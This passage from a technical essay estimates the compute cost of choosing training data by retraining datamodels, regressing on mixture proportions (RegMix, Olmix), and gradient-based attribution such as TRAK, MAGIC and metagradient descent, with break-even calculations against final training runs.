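The selection cost, C, is all the compute that goes into choosing the data before the final training run starts. When the weights come from retraining, it is roughly

C = m × c + R

where m is the number of models, c is the cost of training one of them on a random subset, and R is the cost of the regression. A subset run that makes the usual number of passes over its data costs about α times as much as a run on the whole pool, so m of them cost about as much as mα full runs.

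This leaves out the compute for evaluating each network on the target examples, which is usually small. At α = 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network for 24 passes over 25,000 photos, or 600,000 photos counting repeats. Running the trained network on all 60,000 photos in the dataset means processing a tenth as many, and classifying a photo takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so the evaluation adds only about 3%.

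### The bill for CIFAR-10

Each of those runs took 17 seconds on one A100 GPU, so all 300,000 took about 1,400 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on a machine with eight A100s.

A company could easily afford that, but it is enormous compared with the cost of the training run it might improve. Training on all 50,000 photos should take about 34 seconds, and the 300,000 half-size runs processed as much data as 150,000 full ones. That is six models, or three full runs' worth of training, per photo. Anyone who doesn't know which α to use has to train a new set of models for each value they try. The four values that Ilyas and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 required processing as much data as 900,000 full runs, not counting the models they trained for testing.

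For data selection, the regression adds little to the compute used for retraining. One datamodel fitted to the average loss on the target task is enough, and even the slow solver that Ilyas and colleagues started from took only a few GPU-hours to fit one.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a final training run costs T. If the selected data have a compute multiplier of r, a run on them does as well as a run on random data that costs rT. Each final run then saves (r − 1)T, and over N final runs the selection pays for itself only if

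C < N(r − 1)T

For a single run, this is the same as asking whether the developers would do better to skip the selection and spend C on longer training.

The multiplier was about 2 in *DsDm*, which used weights estimated from gradients to choose text for a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Suppose that datamodels fitted by retraining could match this. If the subset runs use the same model and training method as the final run, C is about mαT. Both sides then contain T, which cancels, and the condition becomes

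N > mα / (r − 1)

With a multiplier of r = 2, the CIFAR-10 design would need about 150,000 final runs to save as much compute as its retraining used. With r = 10, it would still need about 17,000.

By the same formula, with r = 2 and α = 0.5, a single final run justifies training only two models, which is too few to rank 50,000 photos. Retraining can therefore save compute overall only if many final runs use the same filter, or if each subset run takes far less compute than the final run.

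Six models per photo may be more than a filter needs, so it is worth asking how much of the benefit would survive with fewer. At α = 0.5, the difference of averages for one example has an error variance of 4s²/m, where s² is the variance of the output between models. If the d examples have independent effects with variance τ², and these account for all the variation between models, then s² = dτ²/4. The error variance is then (d/m)τ². For normally distributed effects and errors, ranking by the noisy estimates gets this share of the gain from a perfect ranking:

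1/√(1 + d/m)

| Models per example | 6 | 1 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible gain | 93% | 71% | 30% | 10% |

Training noise lowers all these figures, while LASSO can raise them if only a few examples matter. Training one model per example instead of six uses five sixths less compute and loses less than a quarter of the gain. But on CIFAR-10 that still takes as much compute as 25,000 full training runs. Training one model per hundred examples takes as much as 250 full runs and achieves about a tenth of the gain.

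The break-even condition leaves out some benefits. In *DsDm*, the model trained on selected text matched a larger one with 1.8 billion parameters, and it takes about 28% less compute to run. For a widely used model, that could be worth more than the saving in training. But nobody knows r until the final run is over, and if the selected data turn out no better than random data, the compute used for selection is wasted.

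### From small photos to web text

The pool in *DsDm* was C4, a public collection of text from English web pages. It contains 216,948,746 sequences of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). The cost figures below are rough estimates that combine numbers from *DsDm* with the CIFAR-10 design, and neither paper reports them.

Six models per sequence would mean 1.3 billion models. The small language models in *DsDm* had 125 million parameters and took 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations each to train. Training them all would take about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly 400 million times the 2.0 × 10²⁰ needed to train the model with 1.3 billion parameters.

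Training only 1,000 of the small models would still take as much compute as 315 runs of the larger one. With a multiplier of 2, the selection would need 315 final runs to save as much compute as it used. It would also have to estimate 217 million weights from 1,000 observations. By the formula above, ranking the sequences by these estimates would get about 0.2% of the possible gain, so the multiplier would be far below 2.

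These small models take a lot of compute because they trained on 84 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for the larger one. *DsDm* also lists a shorter run of the same model on 2.5 billion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations. A thousand of these shorter runs would use only about as much compute as 9.5 final runs. But each would train on about 1% of C4, so the weights would describe the effect of adding a sequence to a very small training set, and there would still be only 1,000 observations.

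Sparsity offers the best chance of reducing the number of models. Under the rule from Lin and colleagues, that number grows with k log d, where k is the number of examples that matter and d is the number of training examples. Moving from 50,000 photos to 217 million sequences would therefore raise it by only 77% if k stayed the same. Their search for 20 poisoned photos took about 2,500 models, so a similar search in C4 might take about 4,400. With the 125-million-parameter models, that would still take as much compute as about 1,400 final runs. A general language task surely depends on far more than 20 sequences, and the number of models grows in proportion to k.

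If the pool grows in proportion to the final model, a bigger final run does not change how many final runs it takes for a filter to save as much compute as selection used. Developers who double the size of a model usually double its training text too, so the final run takes four times as much compute. If the pool also doubles, there are twice as many documents to value and so twice as many models to train. At the same α, each of those models also reads twice as much text, so selection takes four times as much compute too.

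### Why the bill recurs

Sharing the cost over many final runs works only if the same weights, or at least the same trained models, stay useful. How much work a change requires depends on what changes:

| Change | New work |
|---|---|
| A new target task | Evaluate the stored models on it and repeat the regression |
| New documents in the pool | Train more models on subsets that include them |
| Documents removed or rewritten | Train new models on the changed pool |
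| A new model design or training method | Train new models, or accept weights from the old ones |
| A much smaller or larger share of the pool to keep | Train new models at a different α |

A new target takes by far the least compute of these. Running a 125-million-parameter model on 1,000 target sequences takes roughly a 250,000th of the compute used to train it in *DsDm*. Such a model takes up about 250 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage is not much of an obstacle. A team that expects to train specialised models for a hundred different tasks from one fixed pool could therefore spread the compute used for retraining over all of them.

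*DsDm* makes a similar argument for its gradient-based scores. The results of most of the computation can be stored after the first use, so that computation can be spread over every model later trained on the same dataset.

In practice the pool rarely stays the same for long. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe how the developers of Olmo, a series of openly released language models, repeatedly added, removed, rewrote and subdivided datasets across three generations of models. New documents have no weight until models are trained on them. Removals are also hard to handle, because few of the old runs omit all the removed documents. At α = 0.5, half of the runs omit any given document, but only about one in a thousand omits all of a given ten, and practically none omits an entire dataset.

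A linear datamodel still has weights for the documents that remain, but some of those weights will be out of date. For example, a page that had nine copies in the pool becomes much more valuable once the copies are gone.

A new training method raises the same problem, since weights fitted on one network predict another less accurately. Whether to retrain depends on how much of the multiplier the old weights preserve, which is hard to know without trying them.

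### Faster and smaller models

The most direct way to reduce computing time is to make each run faster. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a training method that achieves this on an A100, whereas an earlier method took 34 seconds to reach 93%. If training on half the photos takes half as long, 300,000 such runs would take about 140 GPU-hours with the newer method instead of 1,400.

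That speedup makes datamodels much more practical for research, but it doesn't change the break-even number. If the final run uses the same fast method, T falls by the same factor as C, and the CIFAR-10 design still needs 150,000 final runs to break even. Faster training lowers that number only if it speeds up the subset runs more than the final run. The same paper has a slower method that reaches 96% in 46.3 seconds. Using the 3.29-second method to choose data for it would lower the break-even number to about 11,000 final runs, assuming that the weights carry over and the multiplier is still 2.

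For language models, the equivalent is a proxy model, a small model whose results guide the training of a larger one. A smaller proxy takes less compute to train, but one that is too small doesn't respond to data the way the large model does. To find out how small a proxy can be, Chen and colleagues trained proxies and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of web text and compared how the two sizes ranked the mixtures. The rank correlation was about 0.9 for proxies with at least 15 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with one million.

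They settled on proxies with 30 million parameters, trained on three billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training about 1,100 of these takes as much compute as training the billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. This is a far better ratio than in the C4 example, where about three small models take as much compute as the large one. But the correlation of 0.9 is for mixtures that differ in their proportions of whole topics, so it doesn't show that a proxy this small can be used to identify which individual documents will help a large model.

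### Sampling in stages

The experimenter could also learn more from each run, and so need fewer runs, by using the weights estimated so far to choose later subsets. Ilyas and colleagues did not test this. Filtering only requires knowing whether an example falls above or below the cut-off, so after a first round the experimenter could hold the clear cases fixed and vary only the doubtful ones.

The saving would probably be modest. Holding the clear cases fixed removes the variation they caused, but it doesn't produce more observations of the other examples, because random subsets already give some information about every example in every run. If the clear cases accounted for half the variance of the output, each later run would give about as much information as two of the original ones. That is far too small a saving when the compute has to fall by a factor of thousands.

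Ilyas and colleagues also propose fitting the weights twice. LASSO would first select the examples that seem to matter, and a second regression would estimate weights for those alone. This looks most promising when there are fewer models than examples. But using the same runs for both steps can make the selected examples' weights look more certain than they are, and the usual formulas for confidence intervals no longer apply.

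Lin and colleagues extended their method to nested data, such as a set of users and the examples each one contributed. This suggests estimating weights for large groups first, then for the examples within the groups that matter. Suppose a pool has 1,000 websites with 1,000 pages each, and only ten of the sites affect the target. Estimating one weight per site and then one per page on those ten takes 11,000 weights instead of a million. But this search would miss the pages of a site whose good and bad pages cancel out, because the site would get a weight near zero in the first round.

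### Valuing groups instead of documents

Modeling whole sources or topics instead of individual documents saves the most compute. Developers usually build a language model's training set from a few dozen of these and must decide how much to take from each. A regression can guide that decision too, with the mixture's proportions as inputs instead of a list of which examples were present.

The best-known version comes from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*. They used 17 sources from the Pile, a public text collection that includes web pages, scientific papers, code and email. The procedure closely resembles datamodelling:

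1. Draw 512 random mixtures, based on how much text each source holds but ranging from nearly even to dominated by a few sources.
2. Train a model with one million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's collection of web pages, from the 17 proportions.
4. Use the regression to score a large number of new mixtures, and average the best 100.
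5. Train the large model on that average mixture.

Scoring a million mixtures takes less than ten seconds of processor time. Liu and colleagues estimate that training the 512 small models takes about 2% of the compute for one run with a billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. By the break-even condition, a multiplier of 1.02 would recover that compute on the first run.

To test the predictions, they trained 64 models of the larger size on mixtures not used to fit the regression. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.97 for LightGBM, a program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, and 0.88 for a linear regression. The linear regression is a plain weighted sum, which works well for individual photos but is less accurate here, perhaps because the tenth billion tokens from a source help less than the first billion.

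Training more models improved predictions more than training each model longer. With the same total compute, 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each. Training beyond about 0.25 billion tokens per model improved predictions little, so the experiment could probably have used a quarter of the compute.

Liu and colleagues then compared models trained on several mixtures, using average scores on a set of standard benchmarks:

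| Mixture | Average score | Selection cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 47.3 | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| DoReMi | 46.8 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pile-CC only | 46.8 | 0 |
| The Pile's original proportions | 45.1 | 0 |

DoReMi is an earlier method that adjusts the proportions while a proxy model trains. Liu and colleagues rescaled its published proportions to the 17 available sources, which may have put DoReMi at a disadvantage.

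The gain over the original proportions is clear, but training on web pages alone gets most of it without any compute spent on selection. That simple rule is itself partly a result of the experiment. Liu and colleagues focused on Pile-CC because the loss on it tracked the benchmark scores most closely across the 64 large models. The selection compute in the table doesn't include those 64 runs, though anyone who trusts the finding can now skip them.

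The small models may also have been larger than labelled. Chen and colleagues inspected the public code and found that the "1M" models had closer to 15 million parameters. Liu and colleagues leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which may explain the difference. If 15 million is the right size for counting operations, the 512 runs would use about 30% as much compute as the billion-parameter run, rather than 2%. The filter would then need a multiplier of 1.3 to make up for that compute in one run. This matters little for a larger final run. Liu and colleagues also trained models with seven billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and even the higher estimate is about 1% of the compute for a run of that size.

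### How many groups, and how often

The number of runs depends on the number of groups. Chen and colleagues tested this with 6, 12, 18 and 24 topics and found that the requirement grows in proportion. For g groups, they recommend at least 3(g + 1) runs, or 75 for 24 topics. This is for a regression of the form

loss = c + exp(a · p)

where p is the list of proportions, and c and the list a are fitted separately for each target task. When a source is useful, its entry in a is negative, and each further increase in its share lowers the loss by less.

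In their comparison, this formula predicted best with 75 or more runs, while LightGBM needed more than 118 runs to fit well. Liu and colleagues had 512 runs for 17 sources, which may be why LightGBM did so well for them.

Chen and colleagues improved on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss by adding a penalty that kept the mixture closer to the natural proportions, meaning each group's share of the available text. Part of the lowest-loss mixture's predicted advantage comes from errors in the regression, as does part of an example's extreme weight.

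They also used a simulation to measure how the cost adds up as the pool changes. It began with 24 topics of web text and went through five updates. These added 15 programming languages, then added six other sources, reformatted a collection of scientific PDFs, dropped one source, and divided the PDFs by topic, for a total of 64 groups. Recomputing the whole mixture after every update took 832 proxy runs.

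Their lower-compute method keeps the ratios fixed among the groups that an update doesn't affect. Suppose three groups have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and a fourth arrives. The method treats the first three as a single group, so the regression only has to find the split between old and new. If the best split is 40% old and 60% new, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

| Method | Proxy runs | Improvement over natural proportions |
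|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 832 | 12.2% |
| Freeze all unaffected ratios | 216 | 11.6% |
| Freeze most of them | 272 | 12.0% |
| Reuse the old runs | 268 | 11.4% |

Recomputing everything gave only 10.8% when limited to about as many runs as the less compute-intensive methods. Reusing old runs, the approach most like keeping a pool of trained datamodels, did slightly worse than freezing ratios even with more new runs. This is partly because old runs are useless once a group they contain has been removed or rewritten.

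Freezing works badly when the new data affect the same tasks as the old data. For example, after the programming languages were added, also recomputing the share of web pages about software worked better, because both kinds of data affect performance on code.

With these figures, we can check the break-even condition for a case where retraining saves compute overall. By the six-operations rule, 272 proxy runs take about a quarter of the compute of one final run with a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The best mixture from that method reached the final performance of the natural proportions in about a third of the training steps, a multiplier of 3.05. The first final run therefore saves about eight times the compute used for selection. This comparison favours the method because it uses the best of three random seeds and a baseline whose proportions were not optimised, but a much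 smaller multiplier would still save more compute than selection uses.

### What groups leave out

A regression on groups can only change the share of each source, so it cannot remove the spam from a good one. Liu and colleagues tried finer groups by treating 100 websites as separate sources. Using 1,000 small models, they got a rank correlation above 0.98 on new mixtures, even for models with 60 million parameters. But if C4 were divided into 100 equal groups, each would still contain over two million sequences.

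A useful group can also have too little text. If the regression recommends 40% code and code makes up only 5% of a pool just large enough for one pass, training would go through the code eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore limit how often a mixture may repeat any group, usually to four times. When they tightened the limit, the best mixture shifted towards less useful groups because those had more text available. A filter that ranked individual documents could pick the best ones from those groups too.

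Finer groups recover some of this detail, and the compute they require is predictable. By Chen and colleagues' rule, 10,000 groups would need about 30,000 proxy runs, which take as much compute as 27 of their billion-parameter runs. Each group in C4 would then hold about 22,000 sequences. If the final run used 100 times as much compute as one of those billion-parameter runs, the proxy runs would add only 27% to it. The number of groups doesn't have to grow with the pool, so a large enough final run can justify this kind of retraining, provided that differences between groups of that size are worth knowing.

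## Estimating the weights from gradients

Valuing whole topics takes a few hundred small training runs, but ranking individual documents by retraining still takes far too much computation. The main alternative is to estimate the weights from gradients, which requires only one or a few trained models. A gradient lists how fast some quantity, such as the loss on one example, changes as each of the model's parameters changes. Training already computes gradients, so they are easy to get, but it is hard to use them to predict what the model would have done if it had been trained without a given example.

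### Influence functions

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would shift if one data point counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. The idea is to give each training example an importance weight, which multiplies its loss during training and is normally 1. The effect of including example zᵢ on the output for target x is then roughly

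−∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

Here ∇L(zᵢ) is the gradient of the training example's loss, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. From right to left, ∇L(zᵢ) gives the example's push on the parameters, the inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the parameters (larger in directions where the loss is flatter), and ∇f(x) converts that into a change in the output.

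Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and is fit to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimizing half the squared error. The best θ is their mean, 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 3 because each point contributes 1. If the output is θ itself, the formula gives the 6 an influence of 1. Its true effect is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, since the mean without it is 1.5. The estimate is too small because the formula still counts the deleted point's contribution to the Hessian. Dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/3 corrects this exactly, and in a pool of 50,000 points the correction would usually be tiny.

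The formula works well for models such as logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point. A deep network's loss has many low points, training often stops before reaching any of them, and a run on different data may end up near a different one. The Hessian also has 100 trillion entries for a network with ten million parameters, so every practical version of the formula approximates it.

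When Park and colleagues tested a standard version on CIFAR-10, they used only the gradients of the network's last layer, because adding more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.03 with the non-zero weights of datamodels fitted by retraining. The correlation was 0.00 for TracIn, which skips the Hessian and adds up products of training and target gradients from several points in the run, and −0.03 for random scores.

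### TRAK

TRAK gets around the problem by replacing the network with a simpler model for which an accurate formula exists. Park and colleagues start from the trained parameters θ* and approximate the output near them by a straight line:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*)ᵀ(θ − θ*)

In this approximation, the gradient acts as a list of features for the photo, and the output is a weighted sum of those features. The output, f, is the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), so the network's usual loss equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the loss of a logistic regression. Training the network is therefore roughly the same as fitting a logistic regression to gradients, regardless of the number of classes. Since 1981, statisticians have had a good formula for estimating how leaving out one example changes a logistic regression.

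A gradient has one entry per parameter, which is too many to work with. Park and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to between 1,000 and 20,000 numbers, depending on the experiment. This random projection approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, which are all the formula uses. For a model with 300 million parameters and gradients shortened to 1,024 numbers, the matrix would take up more than a terabyte, so their program regenerates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

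The score of training example i for target x is then

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

where φ is a projected gradient, Φ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label. This has the same shape as an influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. The last factor reduces the scores of examples the model has already learned. An example with pᵢ = 0.6 gets a factor of 0.4, forty times that of an example with pᵢ = 0.99. The full formula also has a correction like the division by 1 − 1/3 above, but Park and colleagues left it out because it made little difference.

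They average the results over several models, each trained on a different random subset of the pool. This reduces the effect of the random seed. It also helps with near-duplicates, because some of the models will have been trained on few of the copies. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the last step is to set small scores to zero, much as LASSO does.

In 2023 this was a large step forward. The table compares TRAK with the retraining-based datamodels that Park and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10:

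| Method | Models trained | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 0.199 |
| TRAK | 20 | 0.271 |
| TRAK | 100 | 0.355 |
| TRAK, with 20 checkpoints from each run | 5 | 0.329 |

The last row uses snapshots from different stages of the same five runs, which worked almost as well as 100 separate models. If each run uses half the pool, the five together process as much data as 2.5 full runs. Computing gradients for 50,000 photos at 100 checkpoints adds the equivalent of about four more full runs. With a compute multiplier of 2, such a filter would save as much compute as it used after about seven final runs, compared with 150,000 for the original CIFAR-10 datamodels. But a score of 0.329 is less than half of the roughly 0.77 that a perfect method could get on this test.

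TRAK also did well when Park and colleagues tested it by removing data. With 100 models, it was about as good as datamodels fitted to 50,000 models at finding small groups of CIFAR-10 photos whose removal flips a prediction. In another test, they fine-tuned a language model on short abstracts, removed the abstracts that TRAK ranked as most important for certain facts, and trained again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34%, compared with 12% when they removed the abstracts that the benchmark listed as stating the facts and 10% when they removed those with the most similar wording. This is good evidence that gradients can find text that a model learns from even when the text doesn't resemble the question.

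### MAGIC

TRAK mostly leaves out how the model got to its final parameters. MAGIC treats the whole training run as one long calculation, from the importance weights to the model's output, and differentiates it. The result, called the metagradient, has one entry per training example, which is the exact rate at which the output would change if that example's weight increased slightly.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter θ, which is also its output, and is trained for two steps with a learning rate of 0.5. The first step uses example A, with loss (θ − 4)²/2, and moves θ from 0 to 2. The second uses example B, with loss (θ − 6)²/2, and moves θ from 2 to 4.

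We work backwards. B's step added 2 to the output, so B's entry in the metagradient is 2. A's step also added 2, but B's step always moves θ halfway to 6, which halves any earlier difference in θ, so A's entry is 1. The metagradient predicts an output of 3 without A and 2 without B, and retraining would give exactly those numbers.

A real run works the same way, with thousands of steps and a batch of examples in each. Working from the last step to the first, the program reloads the model as it was, works out how the importance weights affected that step, and carries the derivative back to the step before. Storing every intermediate state would take too much space. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solve this with REPLAY, an algorithm that saves a few states and retrains from them to recover the rest. For a run of 10,000 steps split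 100 ways, it stores about 200 states at a time and repeats about two runs' worth of training.

Recovering the states only works if the repeated training is identical to the original, so Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and the order of the data. They also need the training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the importance weights changes the metagradient only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth, and Engstrom and colleagues found that its metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help improve the data. For a CIFAR-10 network, moving the normalisation layers and scaling down the final output helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start measuring from there, but this doesn't estimate the influence of the data used in those steps.

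With these changes, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 on Gemma-2B for random removals of 1% of the data. On the same tests, existing methods scored 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. Those methods predict the average over seeds, which puts them at a disadvantage on the single-model task, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

One metagradient takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, or about 15 minutes on one A100 for CIFAR-10. Each target needs its own metagradient, so covering all 10,000 test photos would take the same compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs.

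### One target is enough, but one step is not

Someone choosing data for a task can avoid most of that computation by using the average loss over the whole target task as the output, since a single metagradient of that average scores every example in the training run. If selection took four runs' worth of compute and gave a multiplier of 2, it would save as much compute as it used after four final runs. With a proxy model that takes a tenth of the compute, it would save more than it used on the first final run.

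A metagradient describes the effect of small changes, but keeping only a tenth of the pool is a very large change. In the two-step example, the metagradient predicts an output of 1 with both A and B removed, but the true output is 0. Ilyas and Engstrom found that MAGIC's LDS was lower when they removed 20% of the data than when they removed 1%. A metagradient also undervalues near-duplicates, as a datamodel fitted with α close to 1 does, because it measures the effect of a slight change to the full pool.

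Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, found that a single ranking can do serious harm when it removes most of the data. They trained reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers a person will prefer. The pool held 155,577 comparisons by users of Arena, a site for comparing AI models, and the target task was a set of more carefully labelled comparisons in maths, science and coding. The table shows the test loss after selecting data with three older gradient methods:

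| Share of data kept | TRAK | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.619 | 0.627 | 0.643 |
| 10% | 1.023 | 1.764 | 1.739 |

A model that gave both answers a 50% chance every time would have a loss of 0.693, so all three did worse than guessing when they kept a tenth of the data. One likely reason is that the user had preferred the shorter answer in 80.6% of the pairs in the tenth that TracIn kept, compared with 40.3% in the full pool. A model could easily learn to pick the shorter answer as a shortcut. Driss and colleagues also repeated the kept pairs so that the number of training steps stayed the same, and this may have caused part of the damage.

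### Re-weighting in rounds

If a metagradient is accurate only for small changes, the natural remedy is to make a small change, train again and compute a new one. Engstrom and colleagues call this metagradient descent. Applied to data selection, it works as follows:

1. Start with a random selection from the pool and train on it.
2. Compute the metagradient of the average target loss with respect to adding a tiny amount of every example in the pool at one chosen training step. This also scores examples that are not in the current selection.
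3. Pick a random fraction of the pool. For each example in it, add a copy if that should lower the loss, or take one away if it should raise it.
4. Train on the new selection and repeat.

Engstrom and colleagues tested this on DataComp-small, a competition in which entrants choose images and captions from a fixed pool and the organisers fix everything else about training. The method beat the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had beaten training on random data, and it needed only a few rounds to pass that entry. However, they built the target set partly from spare examples of the benchmark tasks, so the target closely resembled the test, an advantage that a general-purpose filter would not have.

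The gains from choosing instruction data to fine-tune Gemma-2B were smaller. Accuracy rose from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% with the chosen data on a set of hard reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a general-knowledge test. LESS, an earlier gradient-based filter, scored 35.2% and 41.8%. The results also showed signs of overfitting, which is not surprising with 270,679 adjustable counts and only a handful of target examples.

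Every round requires a new metagradient, which takes three to five training runs, so ten rounds would take 30 to 50. The total can be lower if the chosen step comes late in training, because the backward pass can then stop early.

In their work on reward models, Driss and colleagues reduce this computation by updating the importance weights more often. They divide each training run into segments, usually ten, compute a metagradient through one segment at a time, and adjust the weights before going on to the next. Their method, which they call dataweighting, keeps the whole pool and lets each weight be any non-negative number. Looking only one training step ahead, as some earlier methods did, worked much worse.

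On the Arena data, dataweighting reached a test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for the best selection made with TRAK. In a separate experiment with the same pool and target, it reached 0.557, compared with 0.663 for ordinary training. It also had the lowest loss on three smaller pools, by 0.025 to 0.033. These differences are consistent, though each point for the selection methods comes from a single seed.

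On a pool of 77,000 comparisons, dataweighting needed four passes and 58.3 GPU-hours to reach the point where no other method gave a lower loss for the same compute or less. Its loss was then 0.635. On a pool of 30,000 comparisons by people and 10,000 by suspected bots, it reached that point after five passes and 48.8 GPU-hours, with a loss of 0.637. With less compute, another method was the better choice. The comparison somewhat favours the other methods, because it leaves out the compute used to train the models they take gradients from and to search for the best share of data to keep.

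Driss and colleagues also made the result reusable by learning a formula for the importance weights, rather than a separate weight for each comparison. The formula computes a weight from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It has 4,609 adjustable numbers regardless of the pool's size, and it can score comparisons that arrive later, which an ordinary datamodel cannot do. They learned it with a model of half a billion parameters and about 50,000 comparisons. When they applied it to the full Arena pool, it still improved models with up to seven billion parameters. If this also works for other kinds of training data, it would remove much of the computation needed for each new selection.

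Overfitting is a risk here too. In one experiment the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones raised it while the loss on the target examples kept falling. Anyone using the method needs examples separate from the target examples to decide when to stop.

### Many targets from few backward passes

A rule that caps the credit for each target, or protects the worst-served group, needs separate scores for many targets rather than scores for an average loss. MAGIC needs a backward pass for each target. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores for all the targets from far fewer passes.

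The method relies on one backward pass being able to measure any weighted combination of targets. If fifty photos of horses depend on nearly the same training data, one well-chosen combination captures most of what they share. After each backward pass, a forward pass through the same run computes how strongly each target's scores align with the combination just measured. The estimate for each target is the closest match to its true scores that the measured combinations can produce.

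The two versions, MAGE and SPELL, choose the combinations differently. MAGE minimises the total squared error, so targets with large effects count for more. SPELL weights all targets equally, which suits the LDS. Each did better than the available alternatives at its own goal, both for a CIFAR-10 network and for a language model with 92 million parameters trained on short stories. With a budget of 50 backward passes, scoring 1,000 targets would take a twentieth as many backward passes as MAGIC, plus 50 forward passes. Neither version saves anything for a plain average loss, because one pass already gives the exact answer.

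### Long runs and different seeds

MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from fairly short training runs. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried MAGIC on language models trained from scratch on an equal mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. It failed on a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step back through training, which multiplies it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't hold numbers above about 10³⁸, and 44.7% of the scores MAGIC computed were infinite or undefined.

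Limiting the size of the derivative at each step made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for the other. With 12 retrained subsets per seed, neither value was distinguishable from chance.

Short stretches of training worked much better. When Lee and colleagues started from a saved checkpoint and measured influence over the next 100 steps, a model with 152 million parameters gave LDS values from 0.86 to 0.99. But for the smaller model, the score fell from at least 0.90 to −0.08 when they extended the stretch to 400 steps, and to 0.08 when they used small batches of 64. They changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

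The rankings of individual text blocks did not carry over to other runs, which is more worrying for data selection. With a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09, so a filter built from one run would be almost useless for the next. Differences between kinds of data did carry over, which is another reason to score groups of documents instead of single ones. The importance weights that Driss and colleagues learned do seem to transfer between models, perhaps because they come from many updates over several passes and partly reflect lasting faults such as bad labels.

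Scores can also be a poor guide to what data a model needs. Worked arithmetic examples appeared at more than twice their expected rate among both the 5% of blocks scored most helpful and the 5% scored most harmful. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Dropping the blocks scored most harmful would therefore have removed a disproportionate number of worked examples, the most valuable kind of data in the mix.

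### The wrong optimiser

Some gradient methods also make a mistake that MAGIC avoids. They assume plain gradient descent, in which each step is proportional to the current gradient. Most language models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Leaving out an example therefore affects later steps through those averages as well. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that takes this into account. They compared both versions with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single training step. These are some of the rank correlations:

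| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image network | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but even the corrected version did badly at higher learning rates. The remaining error comes mostly from approximating each step as linear, and it grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training. Exact metagradients should therefore have the same problem. In Deng and colleagues' selection experiments, choosing data during training by looking a small or moderate number of steps ahead often matched or beat scoring everything over the full run. The best number of steps to look ahead was larger when the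 learning rate was lower.

Published scores can depend on a convenient choice of training method. For their BERT tests, Park and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent and removed a layer that limited the outputs, which raised the LDS.

### What retraining still offers

A datamodel describes average behaviour over many seeds, while a metagradient applies to only one. Lee and colleagues found poor agreement between runs, which suggests that some averaging of metagradients is necessary. Averaging over ten seeds would take as much compute as 30 to 50 training runs, which is a tiny fraction of what a datamodel needs but still substantial for a large model.

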